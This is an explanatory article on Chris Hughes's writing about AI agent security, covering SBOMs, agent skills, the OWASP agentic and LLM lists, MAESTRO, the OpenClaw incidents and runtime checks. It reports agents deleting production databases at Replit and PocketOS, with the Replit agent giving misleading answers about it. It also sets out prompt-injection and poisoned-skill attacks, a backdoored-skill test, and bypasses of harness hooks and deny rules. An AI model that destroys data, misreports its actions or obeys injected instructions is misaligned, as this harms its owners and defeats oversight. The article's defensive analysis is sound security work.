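# Chris Hughes of Resilient Cyber on the security and governance of AI agents

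## Chris Hughes and software transparency, from component lists to agent skills

Chris Hughes is an American cybersecurity practitioner and author who writes the newsletter Resilient Cyber and hosts its podcast. Much of his work concerns the software supply chain, the outside components, tools and services that go into a piece of software. In the slides for a talk, *Securing the Software Supply Chain*, he cites a Linux Foundation estimate that open source components make up 60 to 80% of modern software. More recently he has argued that AI agents have the same supply chain problems as other software, as well as some of their own.

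Hughes served on active duty in the US Air Force and then worked as a civil servant for the US Navy and the General Services Administration, according to the biography in his first book, Hughes and Turner's *Software Transparency* (2023). He co-founded the consultancy Aquia. By late 2023 he was also chief security advisor at the security company Endor and a fellow at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to ITPro's *Software inventories may give hackers 'clearer route for attacks'*. On 8 January 2026, he announced in issue 79 of his newsletter, Resilient Cyber, that he had joined Zenity as vice president for security strategy, a title also listed on Zenity's *Chris Hughes* page. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in much of what he now writes about. The newsletter, which had over 31,000 subscribers that January, also sells sponsorships.

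An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending email. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory and permissions and carries out the actions. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains that language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, and nothing inside them enforces a boundary between the two. Hughes covered this explanation in Resilient Cyber's *Week of January 27, 2026*.

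Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures is a public catalogue of ordinary software flaws, whose entries are called CVEs. Resilient Cyber noted that it grew by more than 48,000 entries in 2025, or about 130 a day. One entry from early 2026, CVE-2026-21858, concerns n8n, a tool for building agent workflows, and has the maximum severity score of 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Attackers could use the flaw to take over n8n installations on an estimated 100,000 servers, and the fix was to upgrade to version 1.121.0 or later.

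### The argument of *Software Transparency*

Hughes wrote *Software Transparency* with Tony Turner, the founder of a company that works on critical infrastructure security. The book's premise is that buyers cannot manage the risk of components they cannot see. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on component lists, argues this in the foreword using the example of Log4j, an open source library that Java programs use to keep logs. A severe flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021. It was not especially hard to fix, but most organisations had trouble finding it because the library sat deep inside other products, often as a component of a component, and neither the makers nor the buyers of those products had a record of where it was.

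The proposed remedy is a software bill of materials, or SBOM. Joint guidance from Japan's economy ministry and other government bodies (METI, 2025) defines it as a formal record of a piece of software's components and their supply chain relationships. It should be machine-readable and detailed enough for a user to match it against vulnerability databases. A typical entry gives a component's supplier, name, version and unique identifier, and the larger component it belongs to. When a new CVE appears, a buyer who has these lists can search them for the affected component's name and version to find which products contain it. For Log4j, a database query would have replaced weeks of searching through servers.

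Hughes also raises incentives in his chapter-by-chapter preview, Resilient Cyber's *Software Transparency*: suppliers are in the best position to deal with the risks, but their customers often suffer most from a breach. A component list at least gives customers something to ask about. A US executive order of May 2021 had already called for the government's software suppliers to provide SBOMs, and two machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, were available for them.

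The book comes from inside the SBOM movement, and its technical editor, Steve Springett, chairs the working group behind CycloneDX. But it includes a section on the critics, and Friedman makes only modest claims for the SBOM. He calls it a "data layer" on which others still have to build the tools that turn data into action.

### Objections to component lists

One complaint about SBOMs is that they help attackers as much as defenders. Jamil Jaffer, of George Mason University's law school, told a congressional hearing in November 2023 that SBOMs show adversaries what to go after. Hughes told ITPro that there was some truth in this, but that attackers "seem to be doing just fine exploiting systems and wreaking havoc already". He has a fair point that attackers are not the ones who lack information now, but this does not show that a published SBOM gives them no extra help. The answer probably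 depends on whether a supplier posts its SBOM openly or shares it only with customers.

Quality is a more practical worry. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, observes in *The SBOM Evolution* that governments require only a small subset of the possible fields, and that some tools write "NO ASSERTION" where information is missing. A supplier can therefore meet the legal minimum with a nearly useless document.

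DigiCert's *State of Software Supply Chain Security*, a vendor's survey, found that 11% of respondents actively provide SBOMs. Organisations that receive them may not read them. Tom Alrich, a consultant on the subject, told the security company Cybellum in *SBOMs, VEX, and Bridging the Component Insight Gap With Tom Alrich* that organisations had the documents but no idea what to do with them. The average product has 150 components, which is too many to review by hand. Hughes and Turner anticipated this problem. Their chapter for buyers has sections headed "Do I Really Need an SBOM?" and "What Do I Do with It?", and also covers managing the lists at scale. The guidance is sensible, but buyers need staff and tools to follow it.

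The strongest objection to naive uses of an SBOM is that a flaw on the list may not matter. Pragmatic Security's *Software Bill of Materials* (2023), by a security architect at Adobe, compares two imaginary products. Product A contains 90 known flaws, none rated critical or high. Product B contains 100, of which 3 are critical and 17 high. A may still be easier to attack. If B never calls the faulty parts of its components, all 20 of its serious flaws may be out of an attacker's reach, while one of A's minor flaws may be exposed. The SBOM alone doesn't show which flaws an attacker can reach.

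Hughes's reply to this is VEX, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, which he describes as the context that makes SBOMs actionable. NTIA's *Vulnerability-Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2021) explains that a supplier uses a VEX statement to declare whether a specific flaw in a component affects the finished product and, if it does, what the customer should do. This is the right kind of information, but producing it takes a lot of work because somebody who knows the product has to investigate each flaw. In *How I learned to Stop Worrying and Love the VEX* (2025), Piotr Karwasz, writing for the Apache project that maintains Log4j, asks companies that have done such an analysis to share it with the open source project so that others need not repeat it. Timing is also a problem, because suppliers generate an SBOM when they build a product, whereas verdicts on exploitability change continuously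 afterwards, as *Signal in the Noise* (2026) from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open source security, points out. According to SecurityWeek, attacks have kept increasing since 2021 even with both SBOMs and VEX available, and one researcher attributes this to how organisations use the data.

### The supply-chain attacks of 2026

Hughes has since moved some way from the book's position. In an essay from the spring of 2026, Resilient Cyber describes SBOMs and the related scanning as "not worthless" but "reactive by design". Attacks that March changed his emphasis. Between the 19th and the 31st, attackers compromised five widely used projects: Trivy, a tool that scans software for flaws; automation scripts from the security company Checkmarx; the libraries LiteLLM and Telnyx; and Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week. A group called TeamPCP broke into Trivy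 with an AI-assisted tool and about $150. Teams that ran the scanner during a three-day window probably exposed their passwords and keys, and the attackers used what they collected to break into other projects. Microsoft attributed the Axios attack to a North Korean state group.

A conventional SBOM of a product would not list Trivy or the Checkmarx scripts, because developers run these tools while building software and they do not end up in the product. It would list the three libraries, but on the day a poisoned release comes out, no CVE exists to match against the list, so the SBOM does nothing to stop the installation. It becomes useful hours or days later, as it did with Log4j, when someone has discovered the attack and everybody needs to know whether they installed that version.

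Events in March also showed a problem with the usual advice to patch quickly. A company that installs every update at once may install a poisoned one, but waiting leaves known holes open. Hughes stresses the second danger, citing a fall in the average time from disclosure to exploitation from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that exploitation now tends to come a week before the patch. Such averages cover only flaws that attackers did exploit, a small minority of the 48,000, so they don't show how soon a typical flaw will be exploited.

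His answer is to take components only from suppliers that can prove where the components came from. The essay recommends one supplier throughout, Chainguard, which rebuilds open source packages from their source code and sells access to them. Most of the essay's figures on costs and savings are Chainguard's own. The reasoning is still worth considering, because if an attacker steals the password for a package registry and uploads a malicious file, a rebuild from clean source code won't include it. Rebuilding offers less protection when the attacker controls the source code itself. That danger is real. In August 2026, AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026) described ChainDrop, self-spreading malware that reached more than 1,300 packages with about two billion combined monthly downloads. It reportedly began when someone got into a single maintainer's account on GitHub, where most open source projects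 keep their source code.

Ten days later Hughes published "Software Supply Chain Security's Acceleration Problem", on the increasing pace of the year's attacks and how practitioners can get visibility and governance over them. Malik (2026), in *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026*, a report for the security company Rubrik, counted more than 400 incidents between 1 January and 28 July, or nearly two a day. Sonatype, which publishes a yearly survey of open source, found more than 454,000 new malicious packages in 2025, a figure Hughes cited in Resilient Cyber's *Week of February 3, 2026*. These numbers measure different things, since an incident may involve a thousand packages and a malicious package may sit in a registry without anyone installing it. Neither total is evidence of acceleration unless it is compared with an earlier count made in the same way. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August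 2026)* (2026) reports the arrest in Australia of two alleged members of TeamPCP.

Developers' use of AI adds to the pace. Coding agents pull in open source packages as they write, faster than a security team can review them, and they make mistakes that people seldom make. Models sometimes invent package names, and attackers have learned to register those names. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) has a section on models that invent version numbers "at scale".

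### Bills of materials for AI systems

Mario Vuksan, co-founder of the security company ReversingLabs, argued in October 2026 that nearly all of that year's incidents with AI agents had come through the software supply chain. His article, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, is an opinion piece, and he sells supply-chain security, but Hughes had been making much the same case since January. If they are right, an organisation that runs agents needs to know what its agents are made of, and a list of code libraries covers only part of that.

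A bill of materials for an AI system would first have to name the model and its exact version. For an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the list can include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A customer who uses a model over the internet has to trust the provider to say which version is running. The list would also have to cover the training data, since someone who tampers with the data can plant behaviour in the model. CycloneDX and SPDX both have fields for models and datasets, but few developers know, or will disclose, everything that went into a large model. The list would also need the tool servers to which the agent connects, many of them through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The owner of a remote server can change what it does without the customer seeing a new version number. Finally, the list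 would need to include skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that give an agent a new ability.

Hughes has not treated these as equally urgent. Writing in Resilient Cyber in January 2026, he agreed with another writer that exotic threats such as model poisoning had not yet materialised on anything like the scale of ransomware. He expected the real incidents to come from familiar failings in new settings, including the lack of any inventory of tools, MCP servers and agents. The spring essay lists skills, MCP servers and extensions alongside code libraries as layers that developers adopt "with minimal vetting". This suggests that an organisation should list what its agents can access before it worries about their models' training data.

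In the February issue of Resilient Cyber, he also drew attention to a more ambitious idea, someone else's proposal for a "Context Bill of Materials". It would track everything in an agent's context, meaning all the text the model had before it when it acted. In principle, this would catch a hidden instruction in an email as well as a bad component. Hughes noted that this is difficult because context comes from many sources, including many that the user never touches. The record would also look more like a log than an SBOM, because a supplier can write an SBOM once for each release, while an agent's context changes at every step.

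### A code library and a skill compared

The analogy with ordinary components breaks down for skills, though it is also most tempting there. A skill is usually a folder. Hartmann's *Agent Skills* describes one for reviewing code, which has a required text file named SKILL.md, containing metadata and instructions, and optional subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open source office (GW OSPO), describes the purpose of a skill as capturing an expert's way of working in a structured text file. The table compares such a skill with the version of Log4j that caused security problems in 2021.

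| | Log4j core library, version 2.14.1 | A code-review skill |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Supplier, name, version and a unique package identifier | A name and author, as the skill's own metadata give them |
| Contents | Compiled code, with a hash | Plain English instructions and perhaps scripts, with a hash for each file |
| Dependencies | Other libraries, by name and version | Tools, files and web pages, which the instructions may mention only in passing |
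| Known flaws | The identifier leads to CVE-2021-44228, with a CVSS score of 10.0 | Usually no entry to find |
| What decides the harm | Whether the product passes outside text to the faulty function | What the instructions ask for, how the model reads them, and what the harness permits |

Suppose the original skill instructs the agent to read the changed files, look for errors and write a summary. Someone then adds a sentence instructing the agent to send a copy of what it reads to an outside address. The name, author and scripts stay the same. The hash of SKILL.md changes, so an organisation that checks it will notice that the file differs from the one it approved. But correcting a typo also changes the hash, and there is no database in which to look up the new sentence. The sentence is ordinary English, with nothing for a virus scanner to recognise, so someone has to read and understand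 it to know that it is dangerous.

The harm also depends on where the skill runs. The added sentence does nothing in a harness that blocks network access, but it may leak a company's source code in one that lets the agent use its owner's email account. VEX addresses a similar problem for libraries, where the same flaw is harmless in one product and serious in another. A library's flaw can be assessed by the supplier, who can examine the finished product and state whether it is affected. The author of a skill does not know which model will read it or with what permissions, so whoever runs the agent has to make that assessment.

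Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* calls a skill "prose that executes" and argues that skills fall between package security and defences against prompt injection. Package security focuses on dangerous code. Defences against prompt injection are designed to detect instructions inserted into material the agent was only meant to read, but a skill consists of instructions that the user installed on purpose. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, advises people to use skills only from sources they trust, because a malicious skill can direct Claude to act in ways that do not match the skill's stated purpose.

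### OWASP's list of skill risks

OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of software security risks, has tried to bring some order to this area with its Agentic Skills Top 10. An initial version appeared in March 2026, and version 1.0 followed on 17 August. The next day Hughes published an essay about it, "Dangerous Skills". LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Skills Top 10* names the list's author as Ken Huang, who wrote a book with Hughes on securing AI agents.

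The June draft, OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), attributes the danger to a combination of features: a skill runs with all the privileges of the agent that loads it, it mixes instructions with executable code, and the registries that distribute it mostly lack controls on where it came from. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) lists the ten risks in their March wording, beginning with malicious skills and legitimate ones compromised through their supply chain. Over-privileged skills have more access than their task needs, and insecure metadata lets a skill pass for something it is not. Unsafe deserialization is an older programming error, in which software rebuilds stored data without checking it and so runs whatever an attacker put there. Weak isolation means that little separates the skill from the rest of the machine. Update drift happens when a skill changes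 after someone has approved it. The remaining risks are poor scanning, a lack of governance, and the reuse of skills across platforms. According to Adversa AI, the numbering follows a pipeline and does not rank the risks by severity.

A good inventory would help with several of these, especially update drift and the lack of governance, but it would do little about a skill that was malicious from the start.

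Hughes and many others cite a figure of 26.1% for the share of agent skills with at least one vulnerability. Resilient Cyber reported in January that researchers had collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces and found vulnerabilities across 14 patterns, including prompt injection and data leaks. Hughes took the finding as confirmation that "we're extending agent capabilities without adequately vetting what we're plugging in". His February issue gives the base as 31,000 skills, which is the number the researchers analysed out of those they collected. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, cites both this figure of 26.1% and another audit's figure of 36.82%.

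A ten-point gap between two audits of similar material suggests that the result depends heavily on what the auditors count as a flaw. A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't measure attacks, since a skill that asks for broader access than it needs may count as vulnerable even if its author meant no harm and nobody has exploited it. The complaint about counting CVEs in an SBOM applies equally here, and skills have no counterpart to VEX. Better evidence on deliberate attacks comes from ClawHavoc, a campaign that AppSec Adventures puts at over 1,180 malicious skills, and from a test by the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, which Hughes covered in January. O'Reilly uploaded a skill with a deliberately harmless backdoor to the registry for the agent now called OpenClaw. Developers in seven countries soon downloaded it, and it ran commands on their machines.

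Hughes wants supply-chain security for agents, and in February he welcomed a free scanner from Cisco, the network equipment company, as a significant step towards it. The scanner looks for suspicious patterns, traces where data flows, and has a language model judge the skill's text. In the same issue, he endorsed the security company Lakera's argument that language models should not be used to guard against prompt injection because they are open to the same attack: "If your defense can be prompt injected, it's not a defense." These positions are hard to reconcile without qualification. Pattern matching alone will miss a harmful request in unfamiliar words, so the scanner also uses a model to read the skill, but the skill's author can write text to manipulate that model. Hughes's preference for several layers of defence helps reconcile the two positions, since a scanner that catches most bad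 skills is worth having if something else limits the damage from the rest.

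## Frameworks that name and govern the risks of AI agents

In Resilient Cyber's *Agentic AI's Intersection with Cybersecurity* (December 2024), Hughes considered what can go wrong once an AI agent starts to act. He described agentic AI as iterative work by agents that pursue an organisation's goals with little or no human intervention, and called this a big shift.

He has stressed the consequences for identity. An agent needs keys or tokens to use other systems, and security people call the accounts behind them non-human identities. In an issue of Resilient Cyber soon after the essay, he welcomed a $45 million investment in a start-up that finds such accounts and removes access they don't need, and disclosed that he was an adviser to the company. A year later he expected agents to vastly outnumber human users, in organisations that had never managed human accounts well. He was also hopeful,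 because he thought agents could do security work that companies cannot hire enough people to do.

### MAESTRO, a threat model in seven layers

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could attack a system and what to do about it. Ken Huang published MAESTRO, a threat modelling method for AI agents, through the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) in early 2025. Hughes reviewed it that May in "Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely".

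The method divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models: the language model itself.
2. Data operations: the documents, databases and memory from which the agent draws.
3. Agent frameworks: the software that turns the model's output into plans and tool calls.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers, networks and credentials.
5. Evaluation and observability: the tests and logs that show how the agent behaves.
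6. Security and compliance: the controls that cut across all the other layers.
7. Agent ecosystem: the users, marketplaces and other agents with which the agent deals.

An analyst assigns each part of the system to a layer and lists the threats to that layer. The analyst then looks for attacks that cross layers, ranks all the threats by likelihood and damage, and chooses defences. For example, suppose an agent reads customers' emails and issues refunds, and one email contains a hidden instruction to refund $5,000. The model follows the instruction, the framework passes the request to the payment tool, and the infrastructure supplies a key that works for any amount. If the logs record only errors, nobody notices, because every step succeeded. Each layer looks tolerable by itself, but tracing the whole path shows that capping the payment key would be an easy fix.

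In February 2026 Hughes called MAESTRO "the structured methodology our industry needs". It helps people look in places they might forget. But its layers don't include an estimate of how likely an attack is, so ranking attacks depends on the analyst's judgement. Huang and Hughes's book, *Securing AI Agents* (Springer, 2025), covers frameworks of this kind as part of a longer treatment of agents, from their foundations to their deployment.

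### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

MAESTRO starts from the design of one system. A team without the time for that may prefer a short list of things that commonly go wrong, and OWASP released one on 10 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), which announced the list, gives the codes used in the table. Most of the examples are from Sotiropoulos's slides in *Agentic Security* (2026).

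| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's aims replace those of the user. | A hidden instruction in an email gets Microsoft's Copilot to send out earlier messages. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with a tool it is allowed to use. | An agent asked to clear out old records deletes valid ones. |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more access than it should have. | A minor agent picks up a powerful GitHub token and makes private code public. |
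| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious, or someone has tampered with it. | A tool for GitHub returns text that steers the agent into unwanted operations. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code. | A web page persuades Auto-GPT, an early agent, to download and run a script. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts its later work. | Text planted in the memory of Google's Gemini affects its answers weeks later. |
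| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other. | A fake agent with a copied description receives privileged instructions. |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents and grows. | One security agent's false alarm leads others to shut down a network. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds reliable. | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that the agent described as verified. |
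| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts harmfully on its own. | An agent on the coding platform Replit deletes a production database and gives misleading answers about it. |

Hughes's later essay on AARM, a specification for checking an agent's actions before they run, uses the labels AA1 to AA10, which are not OWASP's codes.

The entries overlap, because some describe a cause and others a method or a result. In the Copilot case, known as EchoLeak, the hidden instruction is a goal hijack, but the case is also tool misuse because the harm comes from the assistant's legitimate access to email. The categories are still worth separating because they call for different defences. By OWASP's definition, tool misuse happens within the agent's authorised privileges, so checking whether an agent has permission to delete records won't prevent a harmful deletion. The organisation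 also needs to check which records the agent is about to delete and why.

OWASP's press release (2025) describes more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. According to Sotiropoulos, the public consultation included the US standards agency NIST, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, Airbus and JPMorgan. An expert review board then gave feedback. Its members came from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute, but also from companies that sell AI or security products, such as Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business.

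Hughes sat on this board with Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, which Hughes joined the following month. Hughes disclosed his role when he recommended the list to readers of Resilient Cyber, but his praise is not an outside assessment. His essay is most useful where he adds his own points. He connects the supply-chain entry to the book *Software Transparency*, arguing that many of its principles still apply now that the components include models and tool servers. He also admits that an agent manipulating its user may seem far-fetched, but points to developers who already accept AI-written code without checking it.

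Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that "These are not theoretical risks". Their announcement names a specific incident for six of the ten entries, though some of these, including the Auto-GPT case, were demonstrations by researchers. It gives none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust, so those entries were more predictions than records of past failures. The risks could still be real, since few organisations were running large groups of connected agents in 2025 and failures had little opportunity to cascade.

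### OpenClaw, early 2026

OpenClaw soon provided a case for testing the categories. It is an open-source personal assistant, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, that unpaid volunteers maintain. It can read and write files, send messages and use its owner's connected services. Hughes covered its security problems in two successive newsletters, and most of those problems fit a category on OWASP's list.

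The first, Resilient Cyber (2026) for the week of 3 February, described an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Jamieson O'Reilly, the researcher behind the harmless backdoored skill, found that anyone could read every agent's secret key there and take control of any agent. The underlying mistake, leaving a database unprotected, is much older than AI agents, but the result is classed as identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). Forged posts from a captured agent could also mislead other agents, which would be ASI07.

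A week later, Resilient Cyber (2026) reported Huang's MAESTRO analysis of OpenClaw. Huang found keys for model providers exposed in configuration files and login tokens stored as plain text. Anyone who got into the machine could use these to act as the owner, so this exposure also belongs under ASI03. Huang also found that attackers could inject instructions through uploaded files, a route to goal hijack (ASI01). The security company Snyk found that 7.1% of the skills on OpenClaw's marketplace exposed credentials, a supply-chain weakness (ASI04) that also affects identity.

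The same issue covered CVE-2026-25253, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8. According to its public record, OpenClaw took a server address from a web link and connected to it without asking, sending an access token. An attacker could therefore use a malicious link to steal the token. ASI03 is the closest entry, since the attacker gains the agent's authority, but the flaw is an ordinary web programming error, and exploiting it doesn't require deceiving the model. Three more serious advisories followed within three days. The analyst firm Gartner advised companies to block OpenClaw and replace any credentials it had touched.

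Hughes concluded that "every risk category" on the agentic list had shown up in real incidents that week, but his own reporting doesn't support so broad a claim. The weaknesses he described mostly involved stolen credentials, bad components and injected instructions, and he reported no cascading failures or rogue agents. His reporting does support his narrower prediction from January that familiar failings would appear in new settings.

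### Controls and oversight inside organisations

In July 2025, Hughes introduced his readers to CSA's AI Controls Matrix, which organisations can use to assign responsibility for each of these risks, in "Entering the AI Controls Matrix". A control is a measure that an organisation commits to keeping in place, such as reviewing who has access to a model. The matrix lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains and shows who should be responsible for each, such as the model's provider, the application's developer or the customer. Buyers can use a matching questionnaire to ask their suppliers about the same objectives.

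The allocation of responsibility is probably its most valuable feature. When a company builds an agent on another company's model and runs it in a third company's cloud, each can easily assume that another is watching the logs. The drawback, as with component lists, is that a supplier can tick a box for a control that works badly. A small security team will also struggle to implement 243 controls well, and needs to know which to do first.

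In his essay of 5 August 2025, "AI Adoption: Seatbelts, Air Bags & Oversight Optional", Hughes looked at IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. For the 2025 edition, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM reported that 13% of them had had a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of this group lacked proper access controls for AI. Of the breached organisations, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. One in five had suffered a breach through "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI had average breach costs about $670,000 higher than those with little or none.

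The 97% figure is a share of only about 78 organisations (13% of 600), and without knowing how many of the others had access controls, we can't tell how much the lack of them contributed to the breaches. If nearly all organisations lacked them in 2025, a high figure among the victims would be unsurprising. Similarly, companies that lose track of their staff's AI tools may be careless in other ways that make breaches expensive. The finding on policies is more solid because it describes what organisations had in place and doesn't depend on a causal claim.

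### The 2026 list for LLM applications

OWASP's older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software that uses a large language model, whether or not the model can act. The August 2026 edition was the first to compare experts' opinions with a large body of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners made up 75% of the ranking and the incident data 25%.

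The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most usefully on prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection stayed first because practitioners voted it the greatest risk, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

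This may be right, but it doesn't settle the matter, since the count would also be low if practitioners had overrated the risk. The databases may also be a poor place to look. They mainly record flaws in particular products, which a supplier can fix in a new version, whereas prompt injection exploits a general weakness of language models. And if an attack starts with an injected instruction and ends with stolen data, they might record it as a data leak. Better evidence would come from counting attempted injections as well as successful ones, and from recording the cause of an incident separately from its result.

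The weights alone do not obviously explain the first place either. In a weighted average of ranks, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would score 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), and a risk that came second in both would beat it with a score of 2. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. OWASP must therefore have combined something more detailed than ranks, or allowed some room for judgement.

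Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. It rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti attributes the gap to practitioners who still picture a person believing a chatbot's wrong answer. When a model's output triggers a tool, a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. An agent that files an urgent report about a nonexistent security flaw can waste an engineer's afternoon, and one with access to a live system may try to fix the flaw itself.

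Excessive agency made the most notable climb among the highest entries, from sixth to third. OWASP uses the term for designs that let a model's mistaken or manipulated output cause damage, and it distinguishes excess functionality, permissions and autonomy. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions about invoices. The agent has excess functionality if its tool can delete invoices as well as read them, excess permissions if its account covers every department, and excess autonomy if it can pay a bill without anyone's approval. Votes and incidents both supported this ranking. Bargury, in a press release from OWASP (2026), said this shows enterprises "where to start". Zenity sells protection against this risk, but the agreement between two separate kinds of evidence supports the ranking more than his endorsement does.

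### Hughes's case for attending to the harness

Hughes responded to the new edition on 24 August 2026 with an essay called "It Was Never the Model". Its subtitle states the thesis that practitioners should focus on the harness around the model. OWASP gives much the same advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." It wants developers to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

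Hughes's position makes practical sense because most organisations rent their models and cannot retrain them, but they decide which tools an agent gets, whose credentials it uses and when it has to ask a person. The OpenClaw cases also support his position, since a better model would not have protected the plain-text tokens or Moltbook's database.

The title goes too far, though, as a description of where failures come from. Misinformation is the clearest counterexample, because it starts with the model being wrong and it ranked high in the incident record. At Replit, tighter permissions could have saved the database, but they would not have stopped the agent from giving misleading answers about what it had done. Harmful actions that look like permitted ones are also hard to stop with a harness. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $100, a rule will block a refund of $5,000 but allow fifty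 dishonest refunds of $100, unless someone has also limited the total. Hughes had recognised part of this difficulty in December 2025, when he wrote that traditional rule-based security cannot cover rogue agents. Even if organisations cannot change a model, they can ask how often it makes things up or ignores its instructions when they choose one.

### What organisations can do with a ranked list

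The OWASP lists have given people a common vocabulary. A tester can report an ASI03 problem, and the developer should be able to look it up. An appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps its entries to nine other frameworks, including the agentic list and CSA's matrix, so a company that already follows one of them doesn't have to start over. OWASP's separate list of skill risks covers a single entry, the supply chain, in more detail.

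The rankings deserve less confidence. Three-quarters of the LLM ranking still comes from a vote, and practitioners may vote for what they have read about most. Even perfect industry-wide data on past incidents would not give the right order for a particular company. A hospital whose agent summarises patients' records should worry more about disclosure than a games studio whose agent writes test code, which may have more to fear from a poisoned package. The order is a reasonable default for a team that has done no analysis of its own, but a threat model of the actual system should override it.

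A list of risks also leaves design decisions to developers. For example, OWASP recommends preventing goal hijack by limiting an agent's privileges and validating its intent before it takes high-impact actions. A developer who follows this advice still has to decide which software performs the check, how much of the agent's history that software can see, and what happens to the action when the check is inconclusive.

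## AARM, a specification for checking an agent's actions before they run

In a 2026 essay in Resilient Cyber, Hughes argues that separate software should check an agent's actions at the point where they reach the system they would change. His reason is that a model balances an instruction such as "never delete production data" against its goal, and sometimes follows the goal instead. A limit that must always hold therefore has to be enforced outside the model. Checking an agent's actions while it works, and blocking them where necessary, is called runtime enforcement.

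His main example is the PocketOS incident, in which a coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a production database in nine seconds. The agent could list the safety rules it had broken, so knowing them clearly wasn't enough to stop it. An outside check would have saved the database only if somebody had written a rule that covered the deletion.

Hughes also points to hooks, which Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw all offer. A hook is a place in the harness where the agent's owner can attach a check. Before the agent runs a command or writes a file, the harness passes the details to the check, which can allow, deny or change the action. In his essay on hooks for Resilient Cyber, Hughes takes their spread as a sign that the whole industry has independently reached the same conclusion. But competitors copy each other's features, so six products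 with hooks are weaker evidence than they seem. A hook also isn't always the predictable control he has in mind, since Claude Code users can let either a script or another Claude model make the decision.

Hughes acknowledges that hooks have failed. In February 2026, Check Point Research disclosed that an attacker could put a malicious hook in a code repository and have it run on a developer's machine before any warning appeared. A month later, Adversa AI disclosed that Claude Code ignored its users' deny rules whenever a command had more than 50 parts. Its developers had capped the check to stop the screen from freezing.

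### The study behind 48% and 93%

In both essays Hughes cites research in which agents complied with policy 48% of the time by themselves and 93% of the time with an outside monitor. The figures come from *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each did six tasks, five times with the monitor and five times without, for a total of 90 runs in each condition. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight booked by accident, a reason the airline's policy doesn't cover, and tries calling it a change of plans. The unmonitored agents had the written policy in their prompts, while the monitored agents learned of a rule only when the monitor blocked an action and explained why.

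The agents passed 43 of the 90 runs (48%) without the monitor and 84 (93%) with it. No monitored agent broke a rule, so the other six runs must have failed for different reasons, and the 93% is a pass rate. Hughes calls the 48% "barely coin-flip reliability" and applies it to agents now in production. But the researchers chose every task to provoke a particular kind of violation, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

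A later version of the paper, which calls the monitor FORGE, covers all 164 airline and retail tasks and gives both sides the written policy. The gains in this version are much smaller. The monitor raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

The results on attacks are more impressive. GPT-4.1-mini sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials, despite a prompt telling it not to leak data. With the monitor, it never sent them under any of three sets of rules. On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of attacks on agents, the monitor cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, a drop many businesses would find hard to accept.

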